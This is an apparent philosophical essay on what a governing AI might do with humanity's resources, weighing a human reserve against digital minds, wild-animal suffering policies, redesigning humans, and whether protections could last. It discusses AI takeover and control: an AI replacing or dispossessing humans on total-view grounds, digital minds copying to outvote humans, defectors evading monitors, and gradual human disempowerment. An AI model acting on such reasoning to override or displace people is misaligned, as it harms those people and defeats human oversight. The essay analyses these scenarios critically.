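Haggstrom's objection assumes that value is strictly additive, so that a happy life in the Milky Way adds the same value no matter how many happy lives there are elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss linear views, on which doubling the available resources doubles the achievable value. On such views, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value.

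Linear views can seem fanatical. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. On a linear view, being certain of that future would be far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect use of the whole endowment and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

We can avoid this conclusion if value has an upper limit. A hundred billion galaxies of hedonium might already come so close to the limit that one more galaxy would add almost nothing. What happened elsewhere would then matter to Bostrom's choice, and Haggstrom's objection would fail. But MacAskill and Moorhouse show that this depends on what the limit applies to.

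Suppose diminishing returns apply to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can reach, and it may contain many other civilisations. All the resources we can reach would then make only a tiny difference to the total. A short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so value would still rise roughly in proportion to our resources, and Haggstrom's objection would still apply.

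The limit could instead apply only to the difference that our own civilisation makes. If that limit is low enough, setting aside the reserve loses almost no value. However, we then have to decide how to combine the value of good and bad things. If we apply the limit to the good things and count the bad things separately, a very small amount of suffering can greatly reduce the total value. On one natural version of this approach, a civilisation that used the resources of 10^22 star systems for good things could lose more than half its value if the resources of one star system went to bad things.

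A reserve could easily contain that much suffering if it had predators, parasites and people who were cruel to one another. That suffering might ruin the value of everything else, even if keeping the reserve meant losing almost no happiness. The AI would have a strong reason to make the reserve free of suffering, or not to have one.

If we subtract the bad things from the good before applying the limit, the suffering in a small reserve matters much less. But this version also has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced the happiness elsewhere, adding one happy solar system could raise the universe's value from no better than extinction to more than half the best possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such views implausible.

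Even on these views, diminishing returns only reduce the value lost by keeping a reserve. As long as more happiness always adds something, the AI would do slightly better by giving the Milky Way to digital minds. Someone with another reason to keep humans, such as Cohen's bias towards existing things, could act on it more easily, but someone who cared only about total happiness would still have no reason to keep us.

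A governing AI might be unsure whether value is linear. It could compare linear and non-linear views by treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on each. This has the same effect as counting fractional losses. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that the method gives absurd results when we learn more about the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. By this method, anyone comparing options of a known size should then have given linear views less than a billionth of their previous weight.

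MacAskill and Moorhouse are cautious about comparing theories at all, but they think the more plausible methods give views on which value is unlimited more influence over choices between good futures. An AI that followed such a method would put a lot of weight on the absolute size of the loss, even if it was unsure that value was linear.

### A separate share for each group

Diminishing returns can provide a positive reason to keep humans if they apply to groups. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This view still allows digital minds to replace humans, because ten very happy new minds add more value than one happy human. Group prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off groups, so additional happiness among digital minds counts for less once they have a great deal of it.

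In a simple version, we take the square root of each group's total well-being and add the results. Suppose digital minds produce e times as much well-being from the same resources, and humans receive a share x. The value of the outcome is

√(e(1 − x)) + √x

This is highest when x = 1/(1 + e). If digital minds are 120 times as efficient, humans should get about 0.8% of the resources. At 10,000 times, the share falls to about 0.01%, the same as in policy C. Here the AI has a reason to want the reserve, whereas on the total view it could only tolerate it.

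The result depends heavily on the formula. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half of everything, however efficient digital minds are. The result also depends on what counts as a group. Treating every individual as a separate group brings back ordinary prioritarianism and replacement, while treating all minds as one group brings back adding up their well-being.

Animals make the problem worse. Suppose each of a million animal species counts as a group and is as efficient as humans. Under the square-root formula, digital minds that were 10,000 times as efficient would get only about 1% of the resources. An AI could reverse this by dividing digital minds into millions of groups too. We would need a principled way to decide which divisions matter, and the formula does not provide one.

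This defence fails if value is strictly additive, because the square root makes the same happy life count for more in one group than in another. It is better read as a reason to reject strict additivity than as a reply to someone who accepts it.

### Agreement before anyone has control

The case for policy C changes if nobody can simply choose an outcome. Suppose supporters of the total view and defenders of humanity are competing to decide what a future AI will do. If neither side compromises, the result will be policy A or policy B, depending on who wins.

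Based on the table of policies, supporters of the total view should prefer policy C unless they are at least 99.99% sure of winning. If policy C gives defenders of humanity 90% of what they want, they should prefer it unless they are more than 90% sure of winning. For nearly all odds, then, both sides do better by agreeing to policy C.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the economic idea of gains from trade to conflicts between groups with different values, such as people who value ecosystems and people who value the welfare of individual animals. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise argue that the most likely way for people to deliberately bring about a very good future is through partial moral agreement combined with trade or compromise.

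This reason for a reserve holds even if value is strictly additive. In Haggstrom's example, Bostrom decides alone and can have either universe, so choosing the reserve means giving up the 10^45 beings. When others contest the outcome, supporters of the total view are choosing between a certain 99.99% of the value and a gamble on 100%. They can regard every life forgone as a loss and still think a reserve is the best they can get.

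The bargain depends on uncertainty about who will win. An AI that already has lasting control and cares only about the total has no one left to bargain with. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend policy C as a hedge against moral error and as a way to respect people's different moral views, but an AI that was certain of the total view would see no reason to hedge. Any agreement would therefore have to be built into the AI in a lasting way.

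### Limits on what digital minds can claim

We can also accept that a reserve makes the future worse and still think it would be wrong for the AI to take what humans and animals need. A linear view of value, such as the total view, is compatible with a rule against killing people or taking what they own.

Such a rule would resemble rules we already accept. Shulman and Bostrom mention the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. We do not usually ask whether the money spent on an old man's care could have made several younger people happier. If super-beneficiaries' needs do not automatically override everyone else's, humans may keep something even though digital minds would make better use of it.

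A rule against dispossession could protect Earth and its sunlight even if value is strictly additive. But it would cover only a small part of the galaxy Bostrom wants to reserve, because an AI that used uninhabited stars would dispossess nobody. If value is strictly additive, Haggstrom is right about nearly all of that galaxy, unless an agreement or some other reason supports reserving it.

Even that would mean giving up more than 500,000 digital minds for every living person. Anyone who thinks such a rule can give way when enough is at stake would have to explain why this is not enough. Most of the loss, however, would come from leaving sunlight to seas, deserts, forests and the wild animals that live there, rather than from meeting human needs. Farms and pasture cover about a tenth of Earth's surface and cities far less, so an AI that cared only about people could keep them alive with a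 small part of the planet's sunlight.

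## What would protecting animals require?

Leaving most of Earth's land and sunlight to wild nature might not be good for wild animals. A species can last for millions of years while most of its members die young and in pain, so an AI could preserve every species on Earth and still do very little for individual animals.

### Why most young animals die

The philosopher Kyle Johannsen uses the common wall lizard to illustrate the problem. In one study, only 48 of 194 young lizards reached sexual maturity. Johannsen thinks the great majority of those that died young met "abysmal" fates. Delon and Purves, who recount his example in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018), agree that many of them may have.

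A population stays the same size only if each pair leaves, on average, two offspring that grow up to breed. If one young lizard in four grows up to breed, each pair must produce eight, and six of those will die early. The lizards are r-strategists, which means they produce many young and give each one little care. Many fish produce far more young. If a pair produces a million eggs and the population is stable, all but two of the offspring will die before they breed.

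An AI could not solve this just by rescuing the young. If all eight lizards survived, the population would quadruple every generation, and after ten generations it would be a million times as large. The lizards would starve long before then. Unless lizards have fewer young, most of the young must die early for the species to continue.

The number of animals to protect is huge but very uncertain. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, roughly estimates that there are 100 billion land mammals, 60 billion land birds, a trillion land reptiles, a trillion land amphibians and 10 trillion fish, or about 1,500 animals for every human. O'Brien (2024), who argues that people concerned about the long-term future should include animals, gives a range of 10 trillion to more than a quadrillion vertebrates. Bristlemouths, a group of small fish, may alone number in the quadrillions.

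Whether most of these animals have bad lives is also uncertain. O'Brien assumes they do, because a typical wild animal lives briefly, enjoys little and dies painfully. Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives* summarises the opposite case. Predators often kill quickly, shock may numb the pain, and prey animals probably don't live in constant fear, since constant stress would not help them survive. This case seems more convincing for adults than for hatchlings, which may have only a few hours to enjoy anything. Wild Animal Initiative, which promotes research on the subject, thinks we have almost no idea what life is like for the vast majority of wild animals.

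### Four policies for wild nature

A governing AI could respond to wild-animal suffering in four main ways.

| Policy | Predators | Prey | Species | Animals now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave nature alone | Keep hunting | Mostly die young | Continue until natural causes end them | Get no help |
| Relieve suffering | Keep hunting, with less hunger and disease | Have fewer young, more of which survive | Continue, except perhaps some parasites | Often benefit |
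| Redesign animals | Have descendants that do not hunt | Have descendants with fewer young | Continue in altered form | Mostly stay as they are |
| Let populations end | Die out | Die out | End | Live on without young |

People who otherwise disagree support leaving nature alone. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, describe several of their arguments. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka think wild animals belong to sovereign communities, which humans have no right to reorganise. Others hold that we owe help to animals we have a special relationship with, such as pets, but not to wild animals in general. A less strict version of the policy would repair the damage humans do. Sebo (2021), in *Wild Animal Ethics*, argues that people with quite different moral theories should agree in practice to reduce the wild-animal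 suffering humans cause, where they can do so respectfully and effectively.

Some of these arguments apply less well to an AI. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that no place is truly wild any more, because even a nature reserve exists only as long as humans protect it. An AI that controlled the whole planet would have even more responsibility, since every forest would exist only because the AI allowed it. Another argument for letting nature take its course is that a duty to prevent every harm would take over our lives, but an AI may have no other pursuits to give up. The appeal to sovereignty applies better to an AI because it does not depend on who is powerful. However, a human nation that lost six of every eight children would surely want outside help.

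The second policy is to relieve suffering without changing what animals are. People already do this on a small scale, for instance by vaccinating wild animals against rabies. Philosophers such as Catia Faria and Oscar Horta want people to do more. The article *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) argues that we can justify some interventions now if they offer large benefits and pose small ecological risks. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* considers options including contraceptives in darts or edible pellets, food and water in hard seasons, and treatment for parasites.

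Contraception is the most important of these, because feeding deer through one winter leaves more deer to compete for food the next. If the AI gave wall lizards contraceptives so that each pair had two young instead of eight, and kept both alive, there could be as many adult lizards as before with no early deaths. But the predators that used to eat the other six would go hungry, and if the AI let them hunt, it could not keep every lizard alive.

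The third policy is meant to deal with predators and prey together. Johannsen suggests using gene drives to reduce the fertility of r-strategists. An animal normally passes on a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that gets into more than half of them, so it can spread through a population even if it doesn't help the animals reproduce. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering throughout nature, would also change predators so that they no longer hunt. They could eat cultured meat or, after more drastic changes, plants. In *Conservation Biology versus Compassionate Biology*, he looks forward to healthcare, famine relief and eventually a welfare state for all species.

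Redesigning animals would be hard to sustain. Gene drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, and in long-lived animals they could take decades or centuries to spread. Natural selection would also work against the changes. If one lizard recovered the ability to have eight young, its descendants might soon outnumber the others, so the AI would have to keep correcting its work. Predators might go on killing even when well fed, as domestic cats do. Reducing Suffering's *Will gene drives reduce wild-animal suffering?* warns that making all animals less sensitive to pain would dramatically change ecosystems. A speaker at the Australian National University has dismissed the movement for such changes as "untethered to the realities of biology or human society".

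It is also debatable whether this policy would preserve species. A wolf's descendants might look like wolves but graze like sheep, and whether they still counted as wolves would depend on a largely arbitrary cut-off.

The last policy is to prevent births so that wild populations die out. University of Edinburgh's *Gene drive* explains how this could work for pests. A gene drive that disrupts a gene essential for female fertility would leave a population with more and more males, and an all-male population would die out. The researchers are still testing the principle in mice. Pearce (2020), in *Paradise-Engineering*, lists phasing out all free-living sentient animals as one option. Shiller finds eradicating animal life about as plausible as his proposal for planned human extinction.

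Nobody would have to kill an animal, but preventing starvation would take careful management. Predators would starve if their prey disappeared first, and prey would multiply until they ran out of food if the predators disappeared first. The AI would have to reduce both together and look after the last of each. The policy does not depend on Singer's claim that some animals are replaceable, because every animal could live out its natural life.

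Whether an AI should end wild populations depends on whether wild animals have bad lives. If they do, ending these populations might prevent suffering for as long as Earth stays habitable, which could be another billion years. If most of their lives are good, ending the populations would be an enormous loss, at least on the total view. An AI that was unsure should not start with this policy, because it is the only one of the four that the AI could not reverse.

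### Species or individuals

Conservationists have mostly tried to protect species and ecosystems, and they sometimes kill individual animals to do it. Sandler and Palmer's examples include grey squirrels in Britain, foxes and cats in Australia, and possums in New Zealand. Environmental ethicists defend this priority by citing many kinds of value in nature, including historical, cultural and scientific. Some think a species is valuable because of how it evolved, so in their view even successfully redesigning it would destroy that value.

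Many animal ethicists reply that only the individual members of a species can suffer or enjoy anything, and death may be as bad for a common frog as for a rare one. An AI that followed Cohen might preserve tigers because they are valuable things that already exist, rather than out of concern for each tiger.

Sandler and Palmer describe an objection that combines these worries. If wild animals have terrible lives, if we can't improve those lives, and if their welfare matters more than biodiversity, it seems we should want fewer wild animals. The collapse of many wildlife populations over the past fifty years would then be good news. Many people find this absurd. Defenders of wild-animal welfare can avoid the conclusion by denying any of the three assumptions, and a governing AI would have the best chance of making the second false by improving wild animals' lives.

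The two sides may also have more room for compromise than it seems, because suffering increases with the number of animals, but a species can survive with a fairly small population. An AI could keep every lizard species in a limited area and leave the rest of the land to other uses. This would not satisfy people who value large, self-governing ecosystems. It would also not end the suffering, since even a thousandth of today's wild vertebrates would be at least ten billion animals.

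People who care only about individuals also have a reason to keep species for now. According to Faunalytics, *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* gives extra weight to irreversible losses because today's species may be building blocks for ecosystems in which animals have better lives. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, also favors caution because irreversible changes could prevent later ways of helping animals. But an AI that could rebuild a species from stored DNA would have less reason to keep living members of it.

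### Would an AI find the problem intractable?

Delon and Purves accept that suffering gives us a reason to help wild animals. But they argue that we should intervene on a large scale only if we are confident that we won't make things worse, and they think we can't be confident of that.

Delon and Purves base their argument on the view that an ecosystem can settle into several different states. A disturbance can push it from one state into another, and what happens depends partly on its history. Ecosystems resist such shifts better when several species do the same job, because one can make up for the loss of another. Turning a predator into a plant-eater removes one of the animals doing its old job and may create a competitor for its former prey. Climate change and the way people will use new technology add more uncertainty. They conclude that we have no reason to expect such interventions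 to reduce suffering rather than increase it.

*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* replies that we often have to act under uncertainty, as in wars and pandemics. It adds that our poor record of interfering with nature is weak evidence, because most of those projects had economic or conservation aims and many relied on a less developed science of ecology. It recommends starting with severe diseases, replaceable parasites, cities and farmland, or isolated places such as islands. Delon and Purves welcome small experiments but doubt that local successes would add up to a solution, because the original problem would return if the islands were connected.

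Faria (2023) argues in *Tractability* that calling an intervention infeasible means only that we can't achieve it with our current knowledge. If so, the infeasibility objection might not apply to a governing AI, though some parts of it depend more on human limits than others.

An AI could reduce ignorance more easily than the other parts of the problem. Wild Animal Initiative expects advanced AI to speed up the modelling and monitoring of wild animals, perhaps with drones or with microphones that pick up a single animal's heartbeat. It expects slower progress on experiments that involve handling animals, at least until robots improve. Better models would also be of little use without good measures of welfare. Stress, for instance, is an ambiguous measure because it can rise with pleasure as well as displeasure. A governing AI could build the robots and spend centuries on experiments, but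 an AI that had only recently taken control might know little more about a trout's life than we do.

Human behaviour would also be less of an obstacle, because nobody could release a rival gene drive or change the climate unless the AI allowed it. Public opposition would not stop the AI either, though it could still be reasonable.

The unpredictability of ecosystems is harder to overcome, because tiny differences may still lead to very different results however good the AI's models are. But the AI might not need to predict everything, just as a driver can keep a car on the road without predicting every gust of wind. Pearce (2020), in *Reprogramming The Biosphere*, expects computing power to let us watch and manage every cubic metre of the planet. An AI that did this could notice a famine as it began and bring food.

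Sandler and Palmer doubt that a system engineered this way could still be a functioning ecosystem, and they compare it to a large zoo. The main obstacle for an AI might therefore be the loss of wildness rather than a lack of knowledge. Managing the system so closely could also use a lot of energy, which would strengthen the case for digital minds on the total view.

The AI would not learn how to compare a fox's hunger with a vole's fear just by becoming more powerful, and it would still face the objection that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If a redesigned predator starved, the AI would have caused its death. Given this distinction, Delon and Purves think an intervention would have to prevent much more harm than it caused. An AI that could intervene reliably might meet that standard.

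### Farmed animals and insects

The case for helping farmed animals is simpler. Humans cause their suffering and could stop without redesigning an ecosystem. O'Brien estimates that the animals we use for food suffer a total of about 16 billion years each year. To estimate wild suffering, he supposes that ten trillion wild animals die each year after one minute of net suffering each, which comes to nearly 20 million years. With a quadrillion deaths, the total would be nearly two billion years. On these figures, farmed animals suffer more in total than wild ones, unless wild animals suffer for much longer than a minute on average.

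O'Brien intends his figures for wild animals to be cautious, and many animals die slowly of hunger or disease. He also focuses on wild animals because their suffering could outlast farming by hundreds of millions of years. Still, a governing AI trying to reduce suffering quickly would have good reason to start with farms.

The AI might not have to take away anyone's meat, since it could make a substitute from cultured cells. But O'Brien points out that people might pay more for meat from real animals because it seems natural or authentic. An AI that only satisfied such preferences could keep factory farms running indefinitely. It might also create new kinds of animal for people to use, such as pigs bred for organ transplants or laboratory animals with deliberately weakened immune systems.

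Ending animal farming would create another conflict between preserving and protecting animals. Most farmed animals exist only because people breed them, so their numbers would fall sharply. Some breeds' bodies also make a comfortable life difficult. An AI could let existing animals live out their lives in sanctuaries and preserve a species such as the chicken without preserving the breeds that suffer most.

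Insects are harder because we don't know whether they feel anything. Sandler and Palmer report general agreement that mammals and birds are sentient, and strong evidence for reptiles, amphibians, bony fish and cephalopods such as octopuses. Recent research suggests that crabs and their relatives are sentient too, but claims about insects remain controversial. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Five questions about wild animal suffering* argues that even a modest chance of sentience should concern us when there are so many animals.

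*Three preconditions for helping wild animals at scale* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch's precautionary principle that when animals may face serious harm, uncertainty about their sentience should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective ways of preventing it. This is sensible advice when deciding how to kill a lobster, but it is harder to apply to every insect on Earth. If the AI gives ants a 1% chance of being sentient, a million ants count in expectation as much as 10,000 sentient ones. Unless each insect's experiences matter very little, insects could then outweigh birds and mammals so heavily that they determine the AI's whole policy for nature.

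The AI could avoid this by giving animals weight in proportion to their body size or their number of neurons. But it is hard to explain why size alone should make an animal's pain matter more. Letting insects die out as a precaution could starve birds, which are almost certainly sentient. A narrower measure would be to eliminate the New World screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat the flesh of living animals. Even if the flies are sentient, preventing their births would not hurt them.

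### Wildlife on other planets

O'Brien argues that the usual case for caring about the long-term future also applies to animals. Suffering in a billion years is as bad as suffering today, the future could contain vast numbers of animals, we should help others when doing so doesn't demand too much of us, and some of our choices now could affect those animals.

O'Brien is replying partly to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argues that helping people has indirect benefits that helping animals lacks, because people go on to improve the future. O'Brien accepts this for measures such as giving painkillers to farmed animals. But abolishing factory farming before humans settle space might permanently keep it off other planets, which would be a very large indirect benefit.

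Wild animals could spread to other planets too. Toby Ord has suggested that humanity might one day take species there to save them from extinction. People might also send microbes, on purpose or by accident, that could evolve into sentient animals. In a summary that Babel reposted on the EA Forum, Tomasik fears that our descendants may spread life in these ways, or create sentient simulations, without thinking much about the animals.

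Even by O'Brien's cautious estimates, if wildlife survived on one planet for a billion years, the animals would experience about 18 quadrillion years of suffering in total. Reducing the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points would, in expectation, prevent as much suffering as ending all farm animal suffering for more than a thousand years.

Others think that an advanced AI would have better uses for those planets. *Alice and Bob on big-picture worldviews* contains an early version of this argument, in which an AI that served humans and ignored animals would use resources so efficiently that computers would replace even human bodies. A fuller version has four steps:

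1. An AI aligned with human wishes would use the resources of space for what people want most.
2. People value nature, but they usually give it up when it competes with other things they want, as the loss of wild land over the past two centuries shows.
3. Wild suffering could outweigh human happiness only if wilderness took up a large share of the resources.
4. Nature produces suffering only as a side effect, whereas the AI would be deliberately producing happiness, so the happiness would probably be much greater.

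This is a good reason to doubt that wilderness would fill most of the universe, but a small share could still be enormous. If humans gave nature a thousandth of the two million galaxies they would get under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, wilderness would fill two thousand galaxies. There might be more happiness elsewhere than suffering in the wilderness, but it would not help the animals. The argument will not reassure anyone who thinks that happiness in one life cannot make up for agony in another.

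It also assumes that the AI takes control before people spread life to other planets, and that it stays in control. Sending microbes to another planet is cheap, and people could do it before any AI governs. Even a future designed for efficiency might include animals. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 70 million. O'Brien suggests that if the resources needed to run a digital mind depend on its number of neurons, someone trying to create as much pleasure as possible might make digital mice instead of digital people.

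If wilderness is too wasteful for other planets, an AI might conclude that it is too wasteful on Earth as well. This reasoning makes the spread of wild-animal suffering less of a worry, but it also implies that wild animals are less likely to survive at all, unless the AI has a separate reason to keep them.

### Could an AI redesign humans too?

Pearce wants to redesign humans as well as other animals. BLTC, a group that publishes his work, says in *Towards a Post-Darwinian Biosphere* that humanity will soon be able to choose how much suffering there is in our own species and in others. If an AI may redesign lizards because evolution made their lives worse than they need to be, it could give the same reason for redesigning us. Someone who rejects speciesism cannot exempt us merely because we are human.

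Unlike other animals, people can refuse to be altered. This is a strong reason not to alter living adults against their will, but gene editing could be limited to people not yet born, and an embryo cannot refuse any more than a lizard's egg can.

But parents can refuse, and they care about what sort of children they have. An AI that spread a gene drive through the human population would take that choice from all of them. Lizards have no views about their offspring's genes, so this difference does not depend on species membership. Delon and Purves also mention that suffering may contribute to what makes human lives desirable overall. People might not want to lose the capacity to grieve for a friend, but it is hard to see what a deer gains from a parasite.

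Even so, these differences would not rule out every change. Many countries let doctors treat a seriously ill child against the parents' wishes, and an AI might reasonably do the same for a child with a painful inherited disease. The danger is that the AI might come to see ordinary human life as such a disease, because a mind that had never been unhappy might view our lives much as Johannsen views a wall lizard's.

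## Could protection last, and would it leave people free?

An agreement to leave humans 0.01% of the resources is worth little if the other side can cancel it later. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well. The "greater challenge", they say, is to find an arrangement that reliably stops one side from trampling the other afterwards. Humans and animals might have to rely on that arrangement for billions of years, among minds that vastly outnumber them.

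### How copying could undo equal rights

A governing AI could itself enforce the division. But suppose it also treats humans and digital minds as equal citizens, who elect a parliament and receive the same basic income. At first there are 8 billion people and a million digital minds, and the income is ten times what a human needs to live. Every digital mind then copies itself once a month, while the total budget stays the same.

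| Months | Digital minds | Humans' share of the vote | Income as a percentage of what a human needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% | 1,000% |
| 12 | 4.1 billion | 66% | 660% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 49% | 490% |
| 17 | 131 billion | 6% | 58% |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |

In this example, humans lose their majority after 13 months and can no longer live on the income after 17, though nobody has broken a rule or wished them harm. After 23 months, the income covers about three and a half days of living costs a year. Digital minds can still live on it, because each needs only 1/120 as much energy as a human in the earlier comparison. Monthly copying may be unrealistic because copies need hardware, but slower growth only delays these changes. With yearly copying, they would take 13, 17 and 23 years.

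The obvious remedy is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a mind might have to post a bond large enough to support its offspring, apply for one of a fixed number of permits, or share its vote with its copies. A bond would protect the basic income but not the elections, because rich minds could still pay to create voters. Vote-sharing would protect the elections, because the original million minds and all their copies would still have a million votes in total.

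Vote-sharing seems fair when someone makes a copy the night before an election, but much less fair to a copy that has lived for thirty years and has its own friends and opinions. After 23 months of copying, each mind in the example would have about an eight-millionth of a vote. We do not make grandchildren share their grandparents' vote. But if copies earned a full vote after a few years, humans would soon be a minority again.

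Permits would protect both the income and the elections, but the AI would have to enforce them without fail. If a single mind evaded the limit, and it and all its copies each made a new copy every month, there would be more than 8 billion copies in less than three years.

### Property and territory

Humans could instead receive property that no vote can take away, such as a territory or a fixed share of all resources. If the AI divided income equally among everyone, each new copy would reduce everyone else's share, but it would not shrink a territory. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans could live on income from what they own, under a law that all parties accept.

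In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) doubts that law alone could protect people in this way. In his model, an AI that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it. Their leverage is the share of the AI's output that depends on their help plus the share they could destroy in a conflict, and the total must exceed the share of resources that humans need.

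Suppose humans need 1% of the resources. If the AI would lose 5% of its output without their help, it gains by giving them that 1%. If it would lose only 0.3%, and humans could destroy another 0.2%, it does better by giving them less than they need. As the AI becomes more productive, any fixed amount of damage humans can do becomes a smaller share of its output.

Humans would have almost no leverage over a governing AI. Mohseni points out that a law could still protect them if someone enforced it, but the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the governing AI. Property rights would then depend on the enforcer's concern for humans. He recommends securing commitments while humans can still stop the transition, because any later agreement will reflect the AI's greater power.

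People could also lose their property without anyone stealing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AIs might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. It also cites the English landowners who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution. A territory that nobody could sell would be safer, but a family living there couldn't sell its farm to pay for a different life.

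### A majority built to support us

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and would design their successors to want the same. The majority would then be on humans' side, however large it grew.

Mohseni's model can be used to test whether such a majority would last. Suppose supporters leave 0.01% of the resources to humans, while defectors keep everything and can therefore multiply slightly faster. Without policing, defectors would gain 0.01% on supporters with each round of copying. At one round a month, they would double in number relative to supporters in almost 600 years, which is a very short time for an arrangement meant to last billions of years.

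In the model, policing stops defectors from spreading if the average penalty for defection is larger than the share of resources that supporters give to humans. If monitors catch one defector in a hundred and take a tenth of its resources, the average penalty is 0.1%, ten times the 0.01% needed. Monitors drawn from the same population become less reliable as defection spreads, but on these figures defectors take over only once they make up more than 90% of the population. The same policing would fail if humans had 10% of the resources, so a small reserve is easier to defend than a large one.

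The calculation assumes that defectors do not get better at hiding, but Mohseni thinks they might as they become more capable. It also assumes that minds defect one at a time, although trillions of copies of one design could share a fault that turned them all against the arrangement at once.

### Would this manufacture consent?

Shulman and Bostrom think the arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it. But if we design them to endorse it, their agreement is no evidence that it is fair, because we could also have designed minds that were glad to be slaves.

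Schwitzgebel's *New Paper in Draft* (2025) illustrates this worry with Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is designed to be utterly devoted to a disabled girl, and she ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service. Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025) argues that we generally should not design persons to be reliably harmless to humans or to share our goals, because a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests first.

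The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) objects to making digital persons for any purpose. He argues that even if we made them so that they could live freely, that would still be our purpose, and we have no right to impose it on them. If he is right, we should not create any digital persons, whether or not they would form a supportive majority.

Parents shape their children's values too, and few people mind when they teach respect for elders and the law. Many more would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to produce the same respect, because the child could not argue with the edit as they could with a lesson. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel for concerns of this kind, and suggest two ways digital minds may be different.

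One difference is that parents can leave an embryo's genes alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. But having to choose does not entitle them to choose whatever suits them, just as a judge who has to reach a verdict is not entitled to choose the one that pays her best. The other difference is that an edited child might have deeper desires that conflict with the added ones, while designers could make a digital mind without such conflicts. The lack of conflict is not very reassuring, because Klara seems to have none either, and her contentment is what makes her case disturbing.

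A better defence is that digital minds could be less like Klara and more like a decent neighbour, who lives her own life but would not burgle your house. Respecting a small reserve would leave them free to pursue nearly any goal with nearly all the resources. Still, if digital minds were dying for lack of energy while humans held a galaxy they barely used, a self-respecting mind might be right to stop supporting the arrangement. We would therefore need to show that the terms are fair without appealing to the minds' agreement, and to leave the minds able to object. That would be more respectful but would make the guarantee less secure.

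### The zoo objection

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. A pet dog is in this position even when it can roam the house freely, because its owner can restrict it at any time.

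On this account, a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can challenge its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it would never want to harm us, it would have the power to, and we would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs try to please us so that we'll feed them.

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Partnerships between very unequal species tend to last only if the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. If we survived because an AI controlled our reproduction, we would be its domesticated animals.

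In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us a reason to hope that God does not exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives as he pleased. Luck then compares two futures in which luxury corrupts humanity and we set out to destroy alien civilisations. In one, our AI cannot act against our interests, so we succeed, while in the other it can, and it stops us. The second future is surely better, so Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while still allowing the right kind of ruler to step in when it should. He also points out that parents dominate their children, and that removing this power would do them more harm than good.

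Luck shows that some domination may be worth accepting. But his alien example supports only a power to stop us from harming others. It would not justify an AI deciding whom we marry or what we teach our children. The comparison with parents is limited too, as Luck partly acknowledges, because adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Children also become independent as they grow up, which might never happen for humans in a reserve. Luck is also not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

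Sparrow's argument gives a reason not to build a governing AI, but it doesn't count against protecting humans once one exists. An AI with that much power would dominate people with or without a reserve, and letting them die out would not make them freer.

### Alive but without influence

People in a reserve could survive and live well without governing themselves, just as a zoo animal can be healthy and well fed but have no say in how the zoo is run. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. For example, residents of a reserve might run their own towns but have no influence over the reserve's borders.

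Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI set out to take it. They argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials:

1. AI does more of the work, so governments depend less on taxes from human workers.
2. AI takes over policing, defence and administration, so officials can no longer refuse orders and protest becomes less effective.
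3. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AIs to advise them, to draft laws and even to explain what the law is.
4. Governments have less reason to give voters what they want, and it costs them less to take away people's liberties.

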